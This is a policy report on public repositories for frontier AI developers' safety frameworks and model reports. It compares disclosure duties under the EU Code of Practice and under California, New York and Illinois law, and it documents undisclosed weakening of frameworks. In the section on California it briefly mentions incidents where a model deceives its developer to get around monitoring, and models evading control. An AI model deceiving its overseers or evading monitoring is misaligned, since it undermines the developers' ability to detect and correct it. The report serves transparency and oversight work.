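# Public repositories of AI developers' safety frameworks and model reports

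## What is a public repository of AI safety documents, and what problem would it solve?

A public repository of AI safety documents is a collection, open to anyone, of documents in which developers of general-purpose AI models explain how they handle severe risks from those models. These risks include help with making biological weapons, or a model that people can no longer control. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The repository keeps the documents themselves, with their dates and earlier versions, in one searchable place. It might also be called a "transparency centre", the European Union's name for a similar website about disinformation.

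The documents come in two kinds. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from all its models. A model report covers a single model and describes what the developer tested, what it found and which safeguards apply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly publish the results of their pre-deployment tests in a "model card" or "system card", along with basic facts about how they trained the model and where it may fall short. Model cards and system cards both count as model reports here.

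OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes both kinds. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "Tracked Categories" and sets High and Critical thresholds for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying the model for "major deployments". OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards if a model is beyond the High threshold. It reserves the right to redact or summarise, for instance to protect intellectual property.

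A reader would then look for these items in the system card for a particular OpenAI model. Readers need both documents, because a system card that puts a model below High tells them little unless they know how OpenAI defined High at the time, and the framework alone doesn't show whether OpenAI did what it promised.

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act puts extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning general-purpose models at the frontier of capability. It presumes that a model is in this category if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies providing such models at 5 to 15 worldwide. The AI Office, a body within the European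 Commission, supervises these providers.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, and providers that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

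### Website, index, repository, regulator's file

People use the word "transparency" for several arrangements that leave a reader in quite different positions.

The simplest arrangement is for developers to publish the documents on their own websites. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for this as a legal minimum. Under its proposal, a company would post its framework on a public website that it registers and maintains itself, publish a system card when it deploys a new model, and keep copies of its frameworks for at least five years. California has also chosen the developer's website as the place of publication. The documents are public under this arrangement, but the developer decides which ones stay online, and outsiders can't consult the copies in its records unless it shares them.

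An index is a list of links to documents on those websites. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps one for safety frameworks. METR says that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it, and that it hopes to make frameworks easier to compare and critique. An index saves readers a lot of searching, but it still depends on the linked files remaining online.

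A repository stores its own copy of each document, while an index only links to the developer's copy. The difference matters mainly when a developer replaces or removes a file. The index's link then leads to the new text or to nothing, but the repository still has the old text and can add the new version alongside it.

Regulators also hold files that may be fuller than anything on the web, but researchers, journalists and the rest of the public cannot read them. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal, described on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page, where developers confidentially report critical safety incidents and submit summaries of certain risk assessments. In Europe, the AI Office receives full model reports from signatories of the Code of Practice. The public gets a summary of a framework or model report only where one is needed to reduce risks,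 as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, and "similarly safe or safer" models are exempt. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that California requires developers to disclose on their own websites, while the comparable European rules require disclosure directly to regulators.

A register of models differs from a repository of documents because its entries are models, though it might also hold safety documents. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments register the most capable models, so that regulators can see which models exist and identify which ones a rule covers.

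### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Anthropic voluntarily published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, also voluntarily, with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

In May 2024, at an international summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gathered the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks. In that collection, the frameworks of seven companies (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA) first appear between 3 and 17 February 2025. The next summit in the series took place in Paris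 that month. According to Brookings, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary scheme there for public reports on AI risk management.

Legal duties followed. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on this approach. It cites measures in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks, even as the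 federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

In 2023, a safety framework was a company's statement of intentions. Because the law has changed, a regulator may now need to establish exactly what commitments a company had in place on the day it released a model. Anyone who wants to check the regulator's work may need to do the same.

### Why the documents are hard to use

A reader first has to find these documents, and their titles are little help. Anthropic calls its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind uses the title Frontier Safety Framework, and the start-up Magic uses AGI Readiness Policy. Titles also change. Meta's Frontier AI Framework became the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a document called the Frontier Governance Framework, but the two serve different purposes. Microsoft's is its safety framework,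 while OpenAI's has been a companion to its Preparedness Framework since May 2026.

Model reports vary at least as much in their internal structure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model, and counted 947 different section names. Nearly all of the sample came from Hugging Face, so the count describes AI documentation in general better than it describes the reports of the few frontier companies. It still gives an idea of how hard it is to compare reports when developers haven't agreed on headings.

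Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a document is missing or merely late. Google had promised the White House under President Biden that it would publish reports for all significant new public releases. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information on the model's safety tests, as the news site Transformer recounts in *We need to know what's happening with AI*. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Transformer concedes that Google's promise did not clearly require a report on the day of release, but for those weeks an outsider could not tell whether Google had tested the model and not yet published, or had not tested it. A dated record of releases and reports would have shown everyone the gap without a journalist having to notice it, though it would not have shown whether Google had tested the model.

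Changes are harder to spot than gaps. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file with a different text under the same web address or version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname or repairing garbled type, but Meta's was substantive. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework on 3 February 2025. In a copy from 28 March, still marked version 1.1, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covers a model that equals the best existing models without exceeding them. Meta had also reworded the condition that stops a release. Two people who cite "version 1.1" may therefore be citing different rules, and even a carefully kept list of version numbers would not show the change.

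Even when developers announce a revision, they leave out many of the changes. Zhu compared the old and new commitments one by one in eight revisions, by six developers, for which the company had published some account of what changed. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or how firmly it bound the company. Of the 392 material changes, 118 (30%) did not appear in the company's account at all. For another 134, the account mentioned the general area but not what had happened to the commitment. Counting those as undisclosed too raises the share to 64%. The calculation excludes xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of them.

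These figures deserve some caution. Zhu worked alone, using language models for the first round of coding and all the independent checks. Zhu's review of the disputed cases changed the lower figure, originally 53%, more than the higher one, which went from 67% to 64%. The line between a vague mention and no mention therefore depends a good deal on the reader, while the finding that most changes are not properly described seems more reliable. However, the 64% falls to 49% when changes are counted by section of the document instead of by single commitment. That is still a large share, and a reader could see all of these changes by comparing the two texts side by side.

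Across the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. Version 2, from April 2025, keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its change log. Whether a model got the outside testing that OpenAI had promised therefore depends on which version was in force when OpenAI released it.

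The Internet Archive, the non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, has partly solved this problem, and fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from there. But it did not save everything. The change log for Anthropic's second policy document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosted them, and Zhu could not retrieve them. As a result, outsiders cannot use the public record to check the changes Anthropic reports in the log.

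A collection that fills these gaps would be most obviously useful to regulators and researchers. It would also help journalists, companies that build products on these models and have to judge the risk they take on, and employees who want to know whether their employer is keeping its commitments. The public would at least have one place to look for the documents.

### Where the idea comes from

The parts of the repository idea are older than most of the safety documents it would hold. Cousins, Yasseri and colleagues (2023) proposed an open register of "AI cards" with the results of automated tests, so that the public could compare competing systems. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has asked providers to put their legal documentation in one common location and keep earlier versions, though it was concerned with the training data summaries that the AI Act requires, not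 with safety.

The closest precedent for the name "transparency centre" comes from another European code. In February 2023 the signatories of the 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, opened a website with that name. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) describes it as "a single repository" where citizens, researchers and NGOs can find and download the companies' reports. The companies were still filing reports there after the code gained formal status under the EU's Digital Services Act. A transparency centre for AI would do the same for safety frameworks and model reports. It would not need to be a government body. The Commission notes that the signatories of the disinformation code set up their centre and maintain it themselves.

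## Which safety documents must developers publish, and which go only to regulators?

A public repository can only hold documents that developers publish or that regulators are free to release. In the European Union, companies that follow the Code of Practice give their full documents to the AI Office and have to publish at most a summary. California requires the largest developers to publish their documents themselves and to send state officials a few reports that are more sensitive. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which mostly take effect on 1 January 2027.

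### What the AI Office receives

The AI Act has few rules specifically about safety documents. Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider does not have to publish an account of this work. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish only one document, a summary of the content used to train the model.

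The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out a more detailed procedure. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Zacherl (2025) reproduces the full text on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice*.

Under Article 52(1) of the Act, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission after it sees that a model has crossed the threshold for systemic risk, or is about to. A signatory must then confirm its safety framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the European market. To confirm the framework, the company must get the approvals its own governance rules require.

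Under Measure 1.4, the signatory has five business days from confirmation to give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework, so even a company that takes all five days will have shown the AI Office its framework about a week before the release. The same deadline applies to updates, each of which needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the company changed the text.

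Measure 7.7 of the Code requires a signatory to give the EU AI Office access to its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may make only the redactions that national security laws require. It can provide access through a secure channel or a public link. The Code does not prohibit a company from publishing the whole report.

A signatory can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the company's judgment that the risks are acceptable and describe how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but the full test results can come later. People may therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office has all the evidence behind the company's reasoning.

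Signatories must revise the report if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable might do this. For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", a category explained below.

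Some other documents go only to regulators. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also keep detailed descriptions of each model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, and supply them if the AI Office asks.

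A recital in the Code places everything that signatories send to the AI Office under Article 78 of the Act. That article requires the Commission, and others who apply the Act, to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. It protects trade secrets and intellectual property in particular and requires proper cybersecurity for the files. The AI Office therefore can't simply post the full reports online. Article 78 is less clear about passages that contain nothing sensitive. It restricts the officials who receive a report, so a company can still publish its own.

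### What the public gets in Europe

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories promise to publish summaries of their framework and model reports, and of any updates, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

The Code doesn't define when publication is "necessary" or specify who decides, so in practice the signatory makes the first judgment. A company could read the word narrowly and argue that a published summary isn't necessary to assess the risk, because the AI Office already has the full report. This reading would make almost any decision not to publish defensible.

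The text seems to favour a broader reading. Signatories are supposed to study the capabilities of other companies' models when they assess their own, which is hard to do well if those companies publish nothing. In another recital, signatories recognise the importance of engaging academia and civil society in understanding what models do. The Code also explicitly exempts models that pose no new risk, and this exemption would have little purpose if companies could withhold the summaries for most other models too. However, companies can act on the narrower reading until the Commission or a court settles the question.

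When a signatory does publish, it can remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to avoid undermining its safety or security measures. For example, it can leave out details of a filter that would help someone get around it. Measure 10.2 does not require the company to mark where it removed material or explain why. Because the public version is a summary, a reader may be unable to tell whether the company left out a test for brevity or because the result was sensitive.

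To use the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, a company compares its model with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or a newer one for which the company has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code presumes if the company built it, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

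The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference model:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

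Suppose Google releases a small, cheap model that scores below Gemini 2.5 Pro on all the relevant benchmarks. The chairs of the Code's drafting groups named Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025, so it is old enough to serve as a reference model. If the other conditions hold, Google doesn't need to publish a summary for the new model. It must still give the AI Office a model report, including a justification of the comparison.

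This exemption makes sense for a model that really is weaker, because a second summary would tell readers little. But Measure 10.2 doesn't require a company to announce that it used the exemption. An outsider who finds no summary can't tell whether the company considered the model similarly safe, thought publication unnecessary for some other reason, or broke its promise.

The exemption is harder to use for frameworks, because a company can withhold its framework summary on this ground only if all of its models are similarly safe or safer. One new model at the frontier brings the framework back within Measure 10.2, though the company could still argue that publication isn't "necessary".

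Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publication. A signatory could give the AI Office the full report on the day of release and publish the summary months later. The measure doesn't require companies to keep old summaries online either. Signatories should send the AI Office a changelog with every framework update, but the Code doesn't explicitly require them to include it in the public version.

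All these commitments apply only to signatories. Meta did not sign, so it has made no commitment under Measure 10.2. If it provides a model with systemic risk, it must still meet the Act's requirements and use other adequate means to show the Commission that it does, but it can do this without publishing a summary. The commitments do apply to xAI, because they all come from the one chapter it signed.

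### The Commission's list and its powers

The Act does provide for one central public record, a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that the list is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The Act sets no date for the first list, and it isn't clear whether the Commission has published one yet.

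Even a bare list of the models the Commission regards as carrying systemic risk would help readers see which ones lack a published summary of their report. The list wouldn't contain the reports or explain why a summary was missing.

The list might also grow long. The chairs of the Code's safety working groups warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest their classification. A list of hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier, would be less useful for finding the most important reports.

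Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91 and run its own evaluation of a model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

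These powers mostly help the Commission get information for itself. A company risks a fine if it refuses to give the Commission a document or supplies a misleading one. It is less certain that the Commission could fine a signatory merely for failing to publish a summary, because fines are for breaches of the Act and the promise to publish is in the voluntary Code.

### California

California's SB 53 makes publication the default. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The details here come from the text of the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

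The law applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties fall on large developers.

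SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" fairly narrowly. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The EU Code also requires signatories to assess "harmful manipulation", such as the use of a model to distort the beliefs of large populations. A report could omit this risk and still comply with SB 53.

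A large frontier developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish its safety framework on its own website, and it must follow that framework. A company that breaks a promise in its framework can face a penalty under SB 53, even if no other law required it to make the promise.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so a changed framework could be in force for a month before anyone outside the company can read it. SB 53 doesn't define "material", and Zhu's comparison of past revisions suggests that developers and outsiders may disagree about which changes are worth mentioning. The company also doesn't have to list its changes or keep the earlier version online, so readers may need their own saved copy to check the justification against the old text.

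SB 53 requires developers to publish a model report, which it calls a transparency report, before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must provide basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. Companies can include all this in a system card instead of writing a separate document for California.

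Developers must publish a report on a model only when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model used only internally needs no public report, but large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the office. The public may see how a developer's framework deals with internal use in general, but only state officials see the summary of the risk assessment.

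The rules on redactions are clearer than in the EU. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers should therefore be able to see that the company has withheld something and why, though they cannot check the justification themselves.

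SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The rule gives companies a reason not to claim in a system card that they ran tests they didn't run, though it doesn't make the documents more detailed.

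Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or breach their own framework. It omits smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish a basic transparency report. The EU's maximum penalty is at least fifteen times as high, even for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California counts as large.

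Incident reports are confidential. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, as are the summaries about internal use and whistleblower reports. The legislature explained in the statute that it exempted these documents because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

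From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymise and combine the information, so readers probably won't be able to match an incident to the system card of the model involved.

### New York

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), aligning the bill with SB 53 addressed her concern that its obligations were broad but not specific enough. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*,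 2026).

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Large developers must publish their framework on their own websites, and any material change and its justification within 30 days. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model. The rules on redactions and false statements are also nearly identical to California's. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California's law omits the words "in detail". That wording might give the Attorney General an argument against a very vague framework, but the public will mostly read the same documents that California already requires.

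New York's rules on confidential reporting differ more from California's than its publication rules do. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will also receive summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

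New York also requires a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement" on file with the office. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and its contacts for official inquiries. Companies renew it every two years, or sooner if important details change. The requirement takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, so a developer that already has a model in use in New York will need to file before then to avoid a breach.

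The statement will identify developers and their owners to the state, but it will contain nothing about the risks of their models, so it is not a safety document.

Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply to large developers, and private citizens can't sue under the law.

### Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds an independent audit as a check on the documents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the main step beyond the California and New York laws. All three laws define a frontier model and a large developer the same way.

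Most of the law's provisions begin on 1 January 2027, and the rules on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets no separate starting date for transparency reports, so these appear to be due from 2027. A large developer's report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little in practice, since a company large enough to be covered by the Illinois law will usually have published a framework under California's.

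Of the three states' statutes, only Illinois's requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The stated purpose is to make claims about models easier to verify. The format could also save a repository a lot of work if companies used similar files, but the statute doesn't prescribe a common template, so two companies could both comply with files that are hard to compare.

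From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the published documents, so unlike an outside reader, it can compare what the company told the public with what the company knew. The company may require the auditor to read the material on company premises and take no copies.

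Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. The report must set out the auditor's recommendations and any material deviations from the law. This will be a new kind of public document, and potentially a very useful one, because all the other documents these laws make public are the developer's own account of its work.

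Illinois officials see no more of the audit than the public does by default. The company sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and if they request access, it only has to give them a version "with redactions". The company keeps the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The legislature evidently expected officials might sometimes hold an unredacted copy, because it exempted such copies from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

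Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are confidential in Illinois too. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The maximum penalties match New York's and also apply to a large developer that fails to have an audit.

From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency and renew it at least once a year. The agency must publish a list of those that have filed.

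### Where the public documents end up

No publication rule in these laws or the EU Code requires a central public collection of safety documents. The three American statutes specify the developer's own website, and the Code mentions the website as an example of where a signatory might publish. The Commission's list under Article 52(6) would contain models, and the Illinois list will contain companies. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking authority, which may allow more central publication there.

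For the largest developers, California's SB 53 may do more than the EU's own rules to determine what Europeans can read about a model's risks. If a large developer releases the same frontier model in California and the EU on the same day, the AI Office gets the full EU Model Report, but the company may decide that a European summary isn't necessary. SB 53 still requires the company to publish a transparency report on its website by that day, and anyone in Europe can read it.

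The Act presumes that a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations carries systemic risk, but such a model falls below the American thresholds, so none of the three state laws covers it. The public depends on Measure 10.2 or on the company's willingness to publish.

The table sets out the main documents. "Signatories" are providers of models with systemic risk that have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

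| Jurisdiction | Document | Who must produce it | Public or confidential | Deadline | Where it must appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full safety framework | Signatories | Confidential | Five business days after confirmation | AI Office |
| EU | Full EU Model Report | Signatories | Confidential | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office |
| EU | Published summaries of both | Signatories, unless exempt | Public, if "necessary" | None | No fixed place; the company's website is the Code's example |
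| EU | List of models with systemic risk | European Commission | Public | None for the first list | No fixed place |
| California | Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public, with redactions | Since 1 January 2026; material changes within 30 days | Developer's website |
| California | Transparency report | Frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Public, with redactions | By deployment | Developer's website |
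| California | Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Confidential | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical incident report | Frontier developers | Confidential | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Safety framework and transparency report | As in California | Public, with redactions | From 1 January 2027, then as in California | Developer's website |
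| New York | Summary of risks from internal use; critical incident report | Large frontier developers; all frontier developers | Confidential | Every three months, or another agreed schedule; 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| New York | Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Filing with the regulator | Before operating in the state; renewal every two years | Department of Financial Services |
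| Illinois | Transparency report | Frontier developers; large ones add machine-readable risk summaries | Public, with redactions | By deployment, from 1 January 2027 | Developer's website |
| Illinois | Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public, with redactions | From 1 January 2028; material changes within 30 days | Developer's website |
| Illinois | Audit summary and redacted audit report | Large frontier developers, from an independent auditor's report | Public | 30 days after receiving the report; annual audits from 2028 | Developer's website, with a copy of the report to state officials |
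| Illinois | Summary of risks from internal use; critical incident report | Large frontier developers; all frontier developers | Confidential | Every three months, or another agreed schedule; 72 hours | Emergency management agency; incident reports also to the Attorney General |
| Illinois | Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Filing with the regulator; public list of filers | From 1 January 2027; annual renewal | Emergency management agency |

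## What would the repository contain?

In the EU's Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues list in detail what belongs in a safety framework (Measure 1.1) and in a model report (Measures 7.1 to 7.5). Developers include much of the same information in the frameworks and system cards they publish.

### What goes into a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates most of the parts that Measure 1.1 lists. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so a gap between the policy and Measure 1.1 doesn't mean Anthropic has broken the Code.

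A framework has to name the triggers for quick checks on a model between full assessments. A trigger can be a date, an amount of computing power, a stage of development or a wider group of users. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for its full assessments in October 2024. It would reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after six months of improvements since the main training run. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

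The company also has to sort each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the current model hasn't reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as a serious step up. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1, the lower one, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

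Acceptance criteria state what the company will do when a model reaches a tier, such as refusing to release it or releasing it with more safeguards. The criteria must include a safety margin, because testers may not have found everything the model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards.

Some thresholds are easier to measure than others. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research would be met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. The CB-2 threshold depends more on expert judgment. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Anthropic's newest model fell short of CB-2, but wanted to know what kind of higher test result would have met the threshold.

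For each tier, the framework describes the safeguards the company would need. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to use classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), controls on who can get exemptions from them, and rewards for people who report ways around them. At the higher threshold, it plans protections at least as strong, applied to a wider range of uses. Anthropic lists these plans in one column of a table and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

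Measure 1.1 also requires a company to forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, to give the forecast as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and to explain its assumptions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no forecast of this kind. The nearest thing in its changelog is a 2024 requirement for informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's test results. If companies published forecasts, a repository that kept the old ones would let readers check them later. A company whose models regularly pass a tier earlier than it expected probably needs a wider safety margin.

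A framework must explain whether people outside the company, including governments, can influence a decision to go ahead other than through the results of independent testing. Anthropic says it will usually seek comments from trusted outsiders on its Risk Reports, in which it periodically assesses the risks of its models together. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive any available comments and make the final decision. The outsiders can therefore try to persuade Anthropic but cannot veto its decision.

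The section on responsibilities should state who is responsible for what. The Code separates the jobs of overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. It presumes that a company has divided these jobs properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk isn't also in charge of research or products. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models and receives reports of possible breaches. The policy doesn't rule out the same person also running research or products, so a reader can't tell from it whether Anthropic meets the Code's condition.

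Finally, the framework describes how Anthropic can change it. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, while California law allows 30 days.

A repository could label the passages in every framework that correspond to each of these parts, so that readers could compare, say, five companies' rules on responsibilities without reading all five documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) already presents the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI alongside the matching measures of the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, could help new developers write documents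 that are easier to compare.

### What goes into a model report

An EU Model Report must describe the model's design, abilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, and how people are likely to use it. Under Measure 7.1, the report must also specify how the company wants the model to behave, including the topics the model should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything).

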